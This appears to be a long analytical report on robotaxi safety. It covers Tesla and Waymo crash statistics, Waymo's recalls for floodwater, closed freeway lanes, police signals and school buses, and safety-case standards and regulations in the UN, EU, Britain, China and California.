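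Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, which gives Waymo's rate as one crash every 98,000 miles. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, so it is not quite certain that Tesla's is worse than Waymo's. Either way, it would be a poor result for cars with a human ready to intervene. Tesla removes the crash descriptions from its federal reports, so outsiders cannot tell which situations caused the crashes.

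Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board. Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis and of its supervised driver assistance have since risen faster than their mileage. But city driving grew from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles in Tesla's driver-assistance reports within a year, so harder roads may explain some of the rise in driver-assistance crashes.

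### The first months in a new city

Waymo enters a new city in stages. It maps the streets, tests its cars with a human supervisor on board, and then usually lets employees ride without a supervisor before it opens the service to the public. In Austin, where public service began in March 2025, Waymo started with a limited area and expanded it as results came in, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Tesla began there three months later, with a monitor in the passenger seat and staff watching remotely.

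If unfamiliar streets made the cars more dangerous, crash rates should be higher at first and then fall. The yearly IIHS figures are compatible with this but do not establish it:

| City | Year | Waymo's police-reportable crashes | Rate per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2023 | 6 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| San Francisco | 2024 | 19 | 1.41 | 2.03 |
| Austin | 2024 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.48 |

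Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was about 10 per cent below that of human drivers in its first full year of driverless operation and about 30 per cent below in the next. The difference between the two years could be due to chance. There were 25 crashes across both years, and if the true rate had not changed, at least as many of them would have fallen in the first year about 18 per cent of the time. In Austin, the two crashes recorded are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

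Introducing driverless cars in stages also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The software improves while the service area grows, so a steady crash rate could mean that better driving has offset the added difficulty of new streets.

In June 2026 Waymo said its safety performance had remained "exceptionally robust" as it expanded to airports and new cities (quoted in Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which supply 89 per cent of the miles. If Waymo had crashed twice as often in Atlanta, the overall reduction would still have been 81 per cent.

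The mileages of the five areas in the table add up to the full 271.3 million, so the total excludes San Diego and several other new cities where Waymo carries passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places that Waymo enters later.

Insurers still have to set a price for those places. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated crash rates for four cities by combining each city's own record with the average of all four. A city's own record counts for more when it has had more crashes and when the cities differ more from one another. The weights on the cities' own records ranged from only 0.12 to 0.46. Jang also trained a network to measure how similar two cities are, so that an estimate for Miami, for example, could draw most on the cities that resemble it. Jang calculated that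 it would take about twelve cities with driverless service to show whether this improves the predictions.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones, matching them by circumstances. The automated vehicles did better in most circumstances, but their odds of an accident appeared to be 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns.

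The study included driver-assistance systems, whose accidents are poor evidence about driverless taxis. Reporting also differed, since automated vehicles had to report minor contacts that human drivers rarely do. And accident records do not show how much each group drove at dawn and dusk. If both groups were equally safe at all hours, but the automated fleet did 14 per cent of its driving at dawn and dusk compared with 3 per cent for human drivers, the odds ratio for accidents at those times would still be about 5.3.

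Jang's later analysis covers only driverless operation and compares the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This suggests that turns are not a particular weakness of driverless cars, but it does not directly test the older result. When Jang used the vehicles' recorded movements instead of the language model's classification, and counted every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn, the ratio stayed below 1 in most versions of the analysis. It rose to 1.24 after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

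No study has yet tested the result for dawn and dusk in a comparable way. Teoh and colleagues combined those hours with daylight. In their data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers, but taxis may do more of their driving at night.

### The selection effect

Operators keep their cars out of conditions they consider too hard, which can lower a fleet's crash rate without any improvement in the software. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in ordinary weather, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and 5 million miles in storms, with 3 per million. Its overall rate is 0.71. If the operator parks the cars during storms, the rate falls to 0.60.

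If Waymo paused service during storms, its crash rate could fall, but the human benchmark would not, because it includes people who drive through them. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for location but not for weather or time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages. Some of this bias makes Waymo look worse, because crash rates are generally higher late at night, when many people take taxis. Snow is rare in all five areas, so it hardly affects the comparison, and the figures contain almost no evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

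The crash data also has a gap at higher speeds. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45 mph.

The comparison excludes freeway crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. This keeps it fair but leaves out the roads where 22 per cent of the human crashes in the IIHS study areas happened. Waymo began freeway service in 2025 and says it has driven too few miles there for a separate comparison. It withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 because of concerns about construction zones, and later resumed. In November, California barred the cars from freeways until Waymo could show that they handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving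 on freeways*. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states. The fleet therefore stopped collecting data on the freeway conditions that had caused trouble, while its surface-street crash rate was unaffected.

Teoh and colleagues want operators to report their mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. Researchers could then properly compare early and late months in each city, and one company with another. Measuring the effect of unfamiliar conditions would also require mileage by weather, light and road type, and a record of when operators kept their cars parked and why.

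## Incidents and recalls of 2025 and 2026

Recall reports are more specific than crash statistics, which average over many streets and kinds of weather and so rarely show which situations a driverless car cannot handle. An American manufacturer that learns of a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA, even if it has already fixed the problem. The remedy for a driverless fleet is normally a software update, and the cars often stay in service.

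Waymo's May 2025 recall of 1,212 driverless cars is typical. The cars' software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024 but no injuries. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the company released an update in November 2024 and had installed it on all the affected cars by late December, months before the recall.

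Five later recalls concern more complicated failures:

| Filed | NHTSA number | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Drove on past school buses that were still letting children on or off |
| Spring 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater, then drove into it |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes again |
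| November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Drove on after losing sight of a police officer who had told them to stop |

The vehicle numbers are counts of cars that ran the software, not of cars that failed. The recalls cover largely the same fleet, so adding the numbers would count many cars several times.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, a Waymo with nobody on board came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross but continued at a lower speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away.

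The sensors and perception software had therefore provided the necessary warning, and the failure was in the decision to continue. Waymo has not explained publicly why the software continued. One plausible reason is that slowing down and driving through is the right response to nearly all the standing water a car encounters. Slowing was also a sensible first step here because it shortened the distance the car needed to stop. With the earlier values for a wet road and a half-second delay, a car needs about 49 m to stop from 40 mph but only 14 m from 20 mph.

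Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD) the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This did not change what the software does when it detects deep water. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*) that it had "identified an area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads and was working on additional software safeguards.

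The filing date varies between sources. The Los Angeles Times gives 30 April, the published report is dated 6 May, and NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives 1 May. Waymo may have revised the report after first submitting it. NHTSA also told Waymo in the reply to file an amended report, because the company had not yet described a final remedy.

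In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were again entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco before the company paused service there. The April restrictions covered only higher-speed roads, and some of these cars may have been on slower streets. Restrictions based on weather and maps also work only if the operator can predict where water will collect.

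### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. The two freeway recalls describe 24 events in which its cars entered closed roads or lanes:

| Date in 2026 | Events | Place and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix, past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks |
| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix, in the same way |
| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area, between cones into lanes with active construction |
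| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Closed lanes, apparently including three cars on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Closed lanes |

The spring events had at least two causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A closed lane can look safer than the open lanes because it has no traffic.

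Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a construction zone as police pursued it. He told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car "sped up". It then left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including changes to how its cars responded to closures. The problem returned a month later in the Bay Area events. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June, and, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the company reported it on 12 June.

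The June remedy went further than the one for flooding. It included software changes intended to:

- recognise freeway construction zones more reliably
- give construction zones more weight relative to other hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone
- improve its response to emergency vehicles in that situation

Waymo also began identifying planned roadworks in advance and allowing more remote assistance for cars that had entered them. It started installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. A gradual return would explain the difference.

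The closed-lane failures that began in October therefore involved cars that already had the remedy. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US 101. The next day, another encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

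The Waymo tried to pass the police. It briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The road beyond the police was probably clear, but the rule against using it was unfamiliar to the system. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the system detected a possible construction zone, and a traffic break on an open freeway might not have met that condition.

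California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The DMV also noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May.

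Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that this suspension began on the same day as the ban. Some later accounts date it to the following week, but it was already public by then. Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo then filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company still had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The recall, which covers every market, lists 11 events. The DMV cited two recent incidents, involving four cars, as examples from California. The traffic break may not be among the 11 events because it was not an ordinary lane closure.

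Waymo replied mainly that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It also described them as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. But 11 events without a collision are too few to show that entering closed lanes is safe. Even if each event had carried a 24 per cent chance of a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no collisions in 11 events.

### An officer hidden from view

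A traffic officer's hand signal still applies after the gesture ends. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and the car stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the filing.

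This failure differs from those in the construction zones because the car had recognised the officer and obeyed. TecnoAndroid infers that the system did not retain the signal once the officer was out of sight. That fits the sequence of events, but the system might instead have retained the signal and wrongly treated it as no longer applying.

A human driver would normally wait for the officer to reappear. To do the same, the software must keep treating the instruction as valid until it detects a new one or has good evidence that the officer has left. It also needs a limit on how long it waits, because otherwise the car could block the road indefinitely if it failed to detect that the officer had left.

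Waymo rolled out a software update between mid-September and 6 November, finishing six months after the crash. It filed recall 26E087 on the same day as the second freeway recall. Waymo says both recalls are meant to strengthen how its system handles these situations (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). When Waymo filed, the whole fleet had been running the update for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to judge whether the failure will return.

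### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back in. In autumn 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

The buses and the rule were not new to the system, and Waymo traced the fault to a change in its software. Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the system then sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off.

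The feature was older, but the two functions conflicted only after the update, so a record of safe encounters with school buses before August would have been misleading evidence about how the cars would behave in September. The case supports the warning in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* against carrying confidence over from one version of learned software to the next.

Waymo's first known event of this kind was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. They installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

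BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. Some of those cars may not have received the fix yet, because the installation took almost two weeks. Waymo's count of 12 covers citations that it linked to one fault, whereas the district listed violations whatever their cause.

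Later events are harder to attribute to the slow installation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, announced on 9 November, into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to identify the causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The update may not have resolved the original conflict, or the cars may have passed buses for other reasons.

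Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This suggests that later updates may have helped, but citations are an incomplete measure because they depend on a camera or a police officer recording the violation. The first known event did not lead to a citation. The cars also met fewer school buses during the summer holidays, which fall between March and November.

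### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in customers' cars is driver assistance that a person must supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the software was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

The investigators set out to assess whether the software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and a camera facing a low sun may record too little detail to show a pedestrian. The software can still slow the car if it detects that the image has become unreliable.

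Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over at any time. But supervision helps less in glare and fog, because they also obstruct the driver's view. If the software continues at full speed, the driver may see an obstacle no sooner than the cameras do.

The four crashes are not enough to show how the software's risk in poor visibility compares with a human driver's. Nobody has published how far Teslas drive on the software in fog, dust or glare. A separate NHTSA investigation of Tesla's software, which followed 58 incident reports, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights, so its cases do not help with this comparison.

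### What the fixes changed

Some of Waymo's remedies changed how the software recognises or responds to a situation, and the others kept the cars away from it.

| Problem | Changes to the software's behaviour | Changes to where and when cars drive |
|---|---|---|
| Floodwater | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | Weather restrictions and map changes |
| Closed freeway lanes, June | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speed | Better avoidance of planned roadworks |
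| Closed freeway lanes, November | Still in development | No commercial freeway service |
| Hand signals | An update to the response at manually controlled intersections | None reported |
| School buses | Staying stopped takes priority over getting out of the way | None reported |

The software changes for construction zones and school buses could in principle work in places the cars had never visited, so a car that recognises construction zones better in Phoenix might also do so in Miami. But violations continued after both changes, so they did not generalise well enough. The only other completed software remedy among the five recalls, the hand-signal update, is too recent to assess.

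Several remedies also applied only under narrow conditions. The flood restrictions applied to higher-speed roads, and the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected a possible construction zone. Such a fix can cover the event that prompted it but miss a closely related one. The planner in *Fail2Drive* that relied on traffic cones had a similar weakness. Engineers could check for this before release by testing the software on variations of the original incident, such as a traffic break for the construction-zone software.

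Operators can keep cars off freeways more reliably than they can keep them out of floods. Freeways are fixed on the map, so an operator can exclude them completely. Floodwater can appear within minutes on a street that was safe when the trip began, and then only the driving system can respond. However, avoiding freeways can make trips longer, and it leaves supervised tests as the only source of experience with closed lanes.

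### Why these lists do not give rates

Land Line, a magazine for American truckers, reports that California had 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 by 19 November, and that 536 of them involved Waymo. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) does not give each company's mileage, so these counts cannot be converted into crash rates.

Even mileage would be an imperfect basis for calculating a rate of closed-lane failures. The most useful figure would be the number of closures the cars encountered, including those they handled correctly. Eleven failures in 100 encounters would be far more serious than 11 in 100,000. Likewise, the school-bus violations are hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

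Without such figures, it is impossible to tell how much the June remedy helped. The first freeway recall lists 13 events over 38 days and the second lists 11 over 40 days, so the daily rate fell by about 20 per cent. But Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period, and by the second it had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Austin. If its daily freeway mileage had tripled, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 73 per cent.

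Both periods also begin and end with a failure, which inflates the daily rate. If the count for the second recall starts at the return to freeways on 25 June, there are 11 events in 138 days. That is less than a third of the rate over the 40 days, provided that there were no unlisted events in the summer.

The events are also not independent. All 13 in the first recall happened on three days, including seven on 18 May. Cars in a fleet share the same software, so if one car misreads a construction zone, every other car that arrives that night may misread it too. The 13 events may therefore represent only about three unfamiliar situations.

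## Safety cases, type approval and permits

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, state officials must decide whether the company has fixed the problem. No single kind of evidence is enough to decide this. A simulator can run thousands of road closures but may leave out unusual ones, and a track test uses a real car but covers only a few layouts. A safety case combines such evidence in one argument. The developer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and an assessor looks for gaps.

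### A safety case for closed lanes in a new city

Suppose a company that drives on Phoenix freeways wants to claim that its system handles closed lanes in a new city. It must first define "handles". Here it will mean that the car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it encounters. The case could have five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
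| The company knows what closures look like in the new city | Local roadwork manuals, survey drives, talks with police and road crews | Improvised closures, or a traffic break |
| The car recognises a closure early enough to stop | Recordings and track tests at night and in rain | Worn cones that become recognisable only at 60 m |
| The car then stays out | Closed-loop simulation of past incidents and variations on them | A competing priority, such as avoiding fast traffic |
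| If the car is unsure, it falls back safely | Tests of the monitor, the stopping manoeuvre and remote assistance | Many cars asking for help at once |
| The evidence applies to the software that will drive there | Version records and repeated tests | A late update that changes how the car interprets the scene |

The company needs all five sub-claims to be true, so the doubts about each add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each sub-claim, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent, and is 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the doubts are independent.

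The weakest part of the company's case is probably its knowledge of local closures. Engineers can test the car's reaction to every closure on their list, but those tests cannot reveal closures missing from the list. Supervised drives in the new city check this more directly. By the rule of three, the cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering one to support the company's figure of 1 in 1,000. Sending 50 cars past each of 60 closures would not be enough, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. That is closer to 60 independent tests, which, even without a failure, would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5 per cent.

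*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that an ODD can limit the scope of a safety case only if the system has ways to stay inside it. So even if the company tries to avoid the problem by declaring closed lanes outside its ODD, the car must still recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

A move to a new city can also go unnoticed if the company words its ODD broadly, since "freeways in dry weather" fits hundreds of cities. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore calls for an exact deployment location in addition to the ODD, which may remain generic. Under that rule, moving from Phoenix to Miami changes the safety case even if the ODD stays the same.

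### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the carmakers' main standard for functional safety, covers faults such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but not well enough. For example, a car might drive between cones because its software gives them too little weight.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

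| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A ramp closure that the car obeys in tests | A row of widely spaced cones that the car drives between in tests |
| **Unknown** | An odd closure that nobody has tested but the car would handle | A traffic break that nobody has tested and the car would try to pass |

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the software or restricting the ODD, then testing whether the change worked. They have to find unknown unsafe scenarios before they can test them, so they analyse what could trigger a mistake, vary conditions at random in simulation, drive for long periods on varied routes and investigate surprises after launch. Once they find a scenario, they can deal with it in the same way as the known ones.

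The standard does not expect developers to find every unsafe scenario. They set a limit for acceptable risk in advance and then estimate whether the remaining risk is below it. An annex shows how to turn a limit on harm into a limit on a more common event:

tolerable rate of the event = acceptable rate of harm / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

P_E is the probability that the event puts someone in danger, P_C the probability that nobody can then prevent the harm, and P_S the probability that the harm is severe. Suppose a company accepts one severe injury per 100 million miles from cars wrongly entering closed lanes. If workers are in the car's path in 20 per cent of wrong entries, cannot get away in 10 per cent of those cases and are severely injured in half of the resulting collisions, the product of the three probabilities is 0.01, so the company can tolerate one wrong entry per million miles.

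About 3 million miles without a wrong entry would support that figure, compared with 300 million miles without a severe injury. This reduction in test mileage depends on the three probabilities, which may change in a new city. If crews there work mostly at night in narrow lanes and are in the car's path 60 per cent of the time, the tolerable rate of wrong entries falls to one per 3 million miles.

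### Standards for novelty, data and platoons

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, was first published in 2020 and covers the whole safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and developers must address the relevant ones and explain why the others do not apply. Developers must also explain how the system detects that it is leaving its ODD and what they will do if the ODD itself changes, for example when a city introduces a new kind of sign.

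UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For closed lanes, an indicator could be the number of times vehicles wrongly enter a closed lane per 1,000 closures, and the developer chooses the threshold.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and 4 systems, including how they should behave at the limits of their ODD. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning and treats a data set as a component with its own safety requirements. Developers therefore specify what the data must cover, check for gaps and review the data when the conditions of use change. An assessor can then ask whether the training data contained any traffic breaks.

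ISO 4272, from 2022, sets functional and operational requirements for truck platooning systems. A platoon still needs its own safety case, because the minimum gap between trucks depends on their brakes, their loads and the road surface that day. A developer that wants to platoon in a colder region would have to show that its estimate of each truck's braking is accurate there.

### The United Nations regulation

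The two regulations that the UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 share most of their technical requirements but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including EU countries, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation serves as a template for national rules and falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

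UN Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. The forum may not adopt its guidance on interpreting the rules until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

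Under the regulation, a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approval process has four main parts:

- An authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds and controls hazards.
- The manufacturer submits a safety case with evidence from simulation, track and road tests, including evidence that its simulations are credible.
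- The authority reviews the case and carries out its own confirmatory tests.
- After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on audits, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, so an assessor could test a car on a closure that the manufacturer had excluded. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would require a vehicle leaving its ODD to aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a human to fall back on. If the system contributes to a crash during testing, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

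The draft guidance also covers instructions from police and other road-safety agents, such as orders to give way, avoid a road or not overtake. This would include the traffic break on Interstate 280. A manufacturer may meet this requirement through remote intervention instead of the driving software. But the drafting group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first version does not address. The San Francisco power cut showed how much a fleet can depend on both. The group expects to work on amendments until January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

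Manufacturers can also interpret the benchmark of a competent and careful driver differently. One might model an attentive driver's reaction time, while another might use crash statistics that include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes them easier to beat. Under the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers must explain their approach, but authorities should not presume that any single approach is better.

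### Europe, Britain and China

The EU already had its own approval route under Regulation 2022/1426, which covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route. The regulation sets criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept and virtual tests, and requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. A national approval authority checks the evidence and runs its own tests. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers those tests and the ODD. Member states keep the right to decide where such vehicles may operate, so type approval alone does not allow a taxi service to operate in a new city.

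Unusually, the EU regulation includes a numerical limit. A footnote gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit for market introduction, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.10. Showing that a system meets the limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 days for 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, and the software would change many times in that period.

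Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to type approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help deployment there by making approval more uniform. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances where the manufacturer intends it to be used. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can later vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027, so this route is largely untested.

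China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legal minimum for market access that replaces a recommended standard from 2024. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Li (2026) reports in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*.

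GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's delegate told the UN forum that the national rules build on the UN draft but are more detailed. They cover remote assistance, according to TechNode, and specify that a car should stop at the roadside if possible, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to IGARR's *China* (2026), assessors review the safety case and run conformity tests. China had already conditionally approved two Level 3 cars, according to Cheng's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those approvals limited the cars to particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing, so using them in another city would require a further decision.

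### Recalls and permits in the United States

American carmakers do not need federal approval before selling a vehicle. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the UN template, including whether it conflicts with American standards. The United States is expected to start its own process for adopting the template, but can decline to incorporate it if it explains why.

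The main federal tool is therefore the recall. The manufacturer has five working days to report a safety defect and must provide a free remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer may challenge in court. A defect notice covers the affected vehicles nationwide and creates a public record that outsiders can compare with later failures.

Recalls are a poor check on how self-driving systems handle unfamiliar conditions, because someone must first identify a defect, usually after a failure on the road. Manufacturers can also install a software remedy without NHTSA's approval, though the agency can open an inquiry if failures continue, as it did over the school buses.

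States decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. Arizona relies largely on a company's written statement that its cars obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition. California requires permits from its DMV, and robotaxi companies must also meet the rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

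### California's rules of April 2026

California revised its permit rules on 28 April 2026 and opened them to heavy trucks. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must drive 50,000 test miles in each testing phase with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones, and prepare a safety case.

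The mileage is a minimum amount of experience and proves little about safety. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles, while American drivers average about one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles.

More therefore depends on the safety case. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no overarching standard exists for automated driving, so a manufacturer may choose its methods but must describe them. It must also describe how its evidence supports the case, but need not submit all the evidence, which the DMV says could be very technical and voluminous. The DMV can later ask for specific information about incidents. It had also proposed that companies developing driverless trucks list every route, but dropped this after they objected to the burden.

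The DMV also no longer requires companies to report every "disengagement", or takeover by a test driver. It considered these reports uninformative because they included routine precautions. Companies now report only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This should remove much irrelevant data, but it may also leave out some of the cases that ISO 21448 covers. If a driver takes over because the car is heading for a closed lane with no sign of a fault, the company might not classify that as a malfunction.

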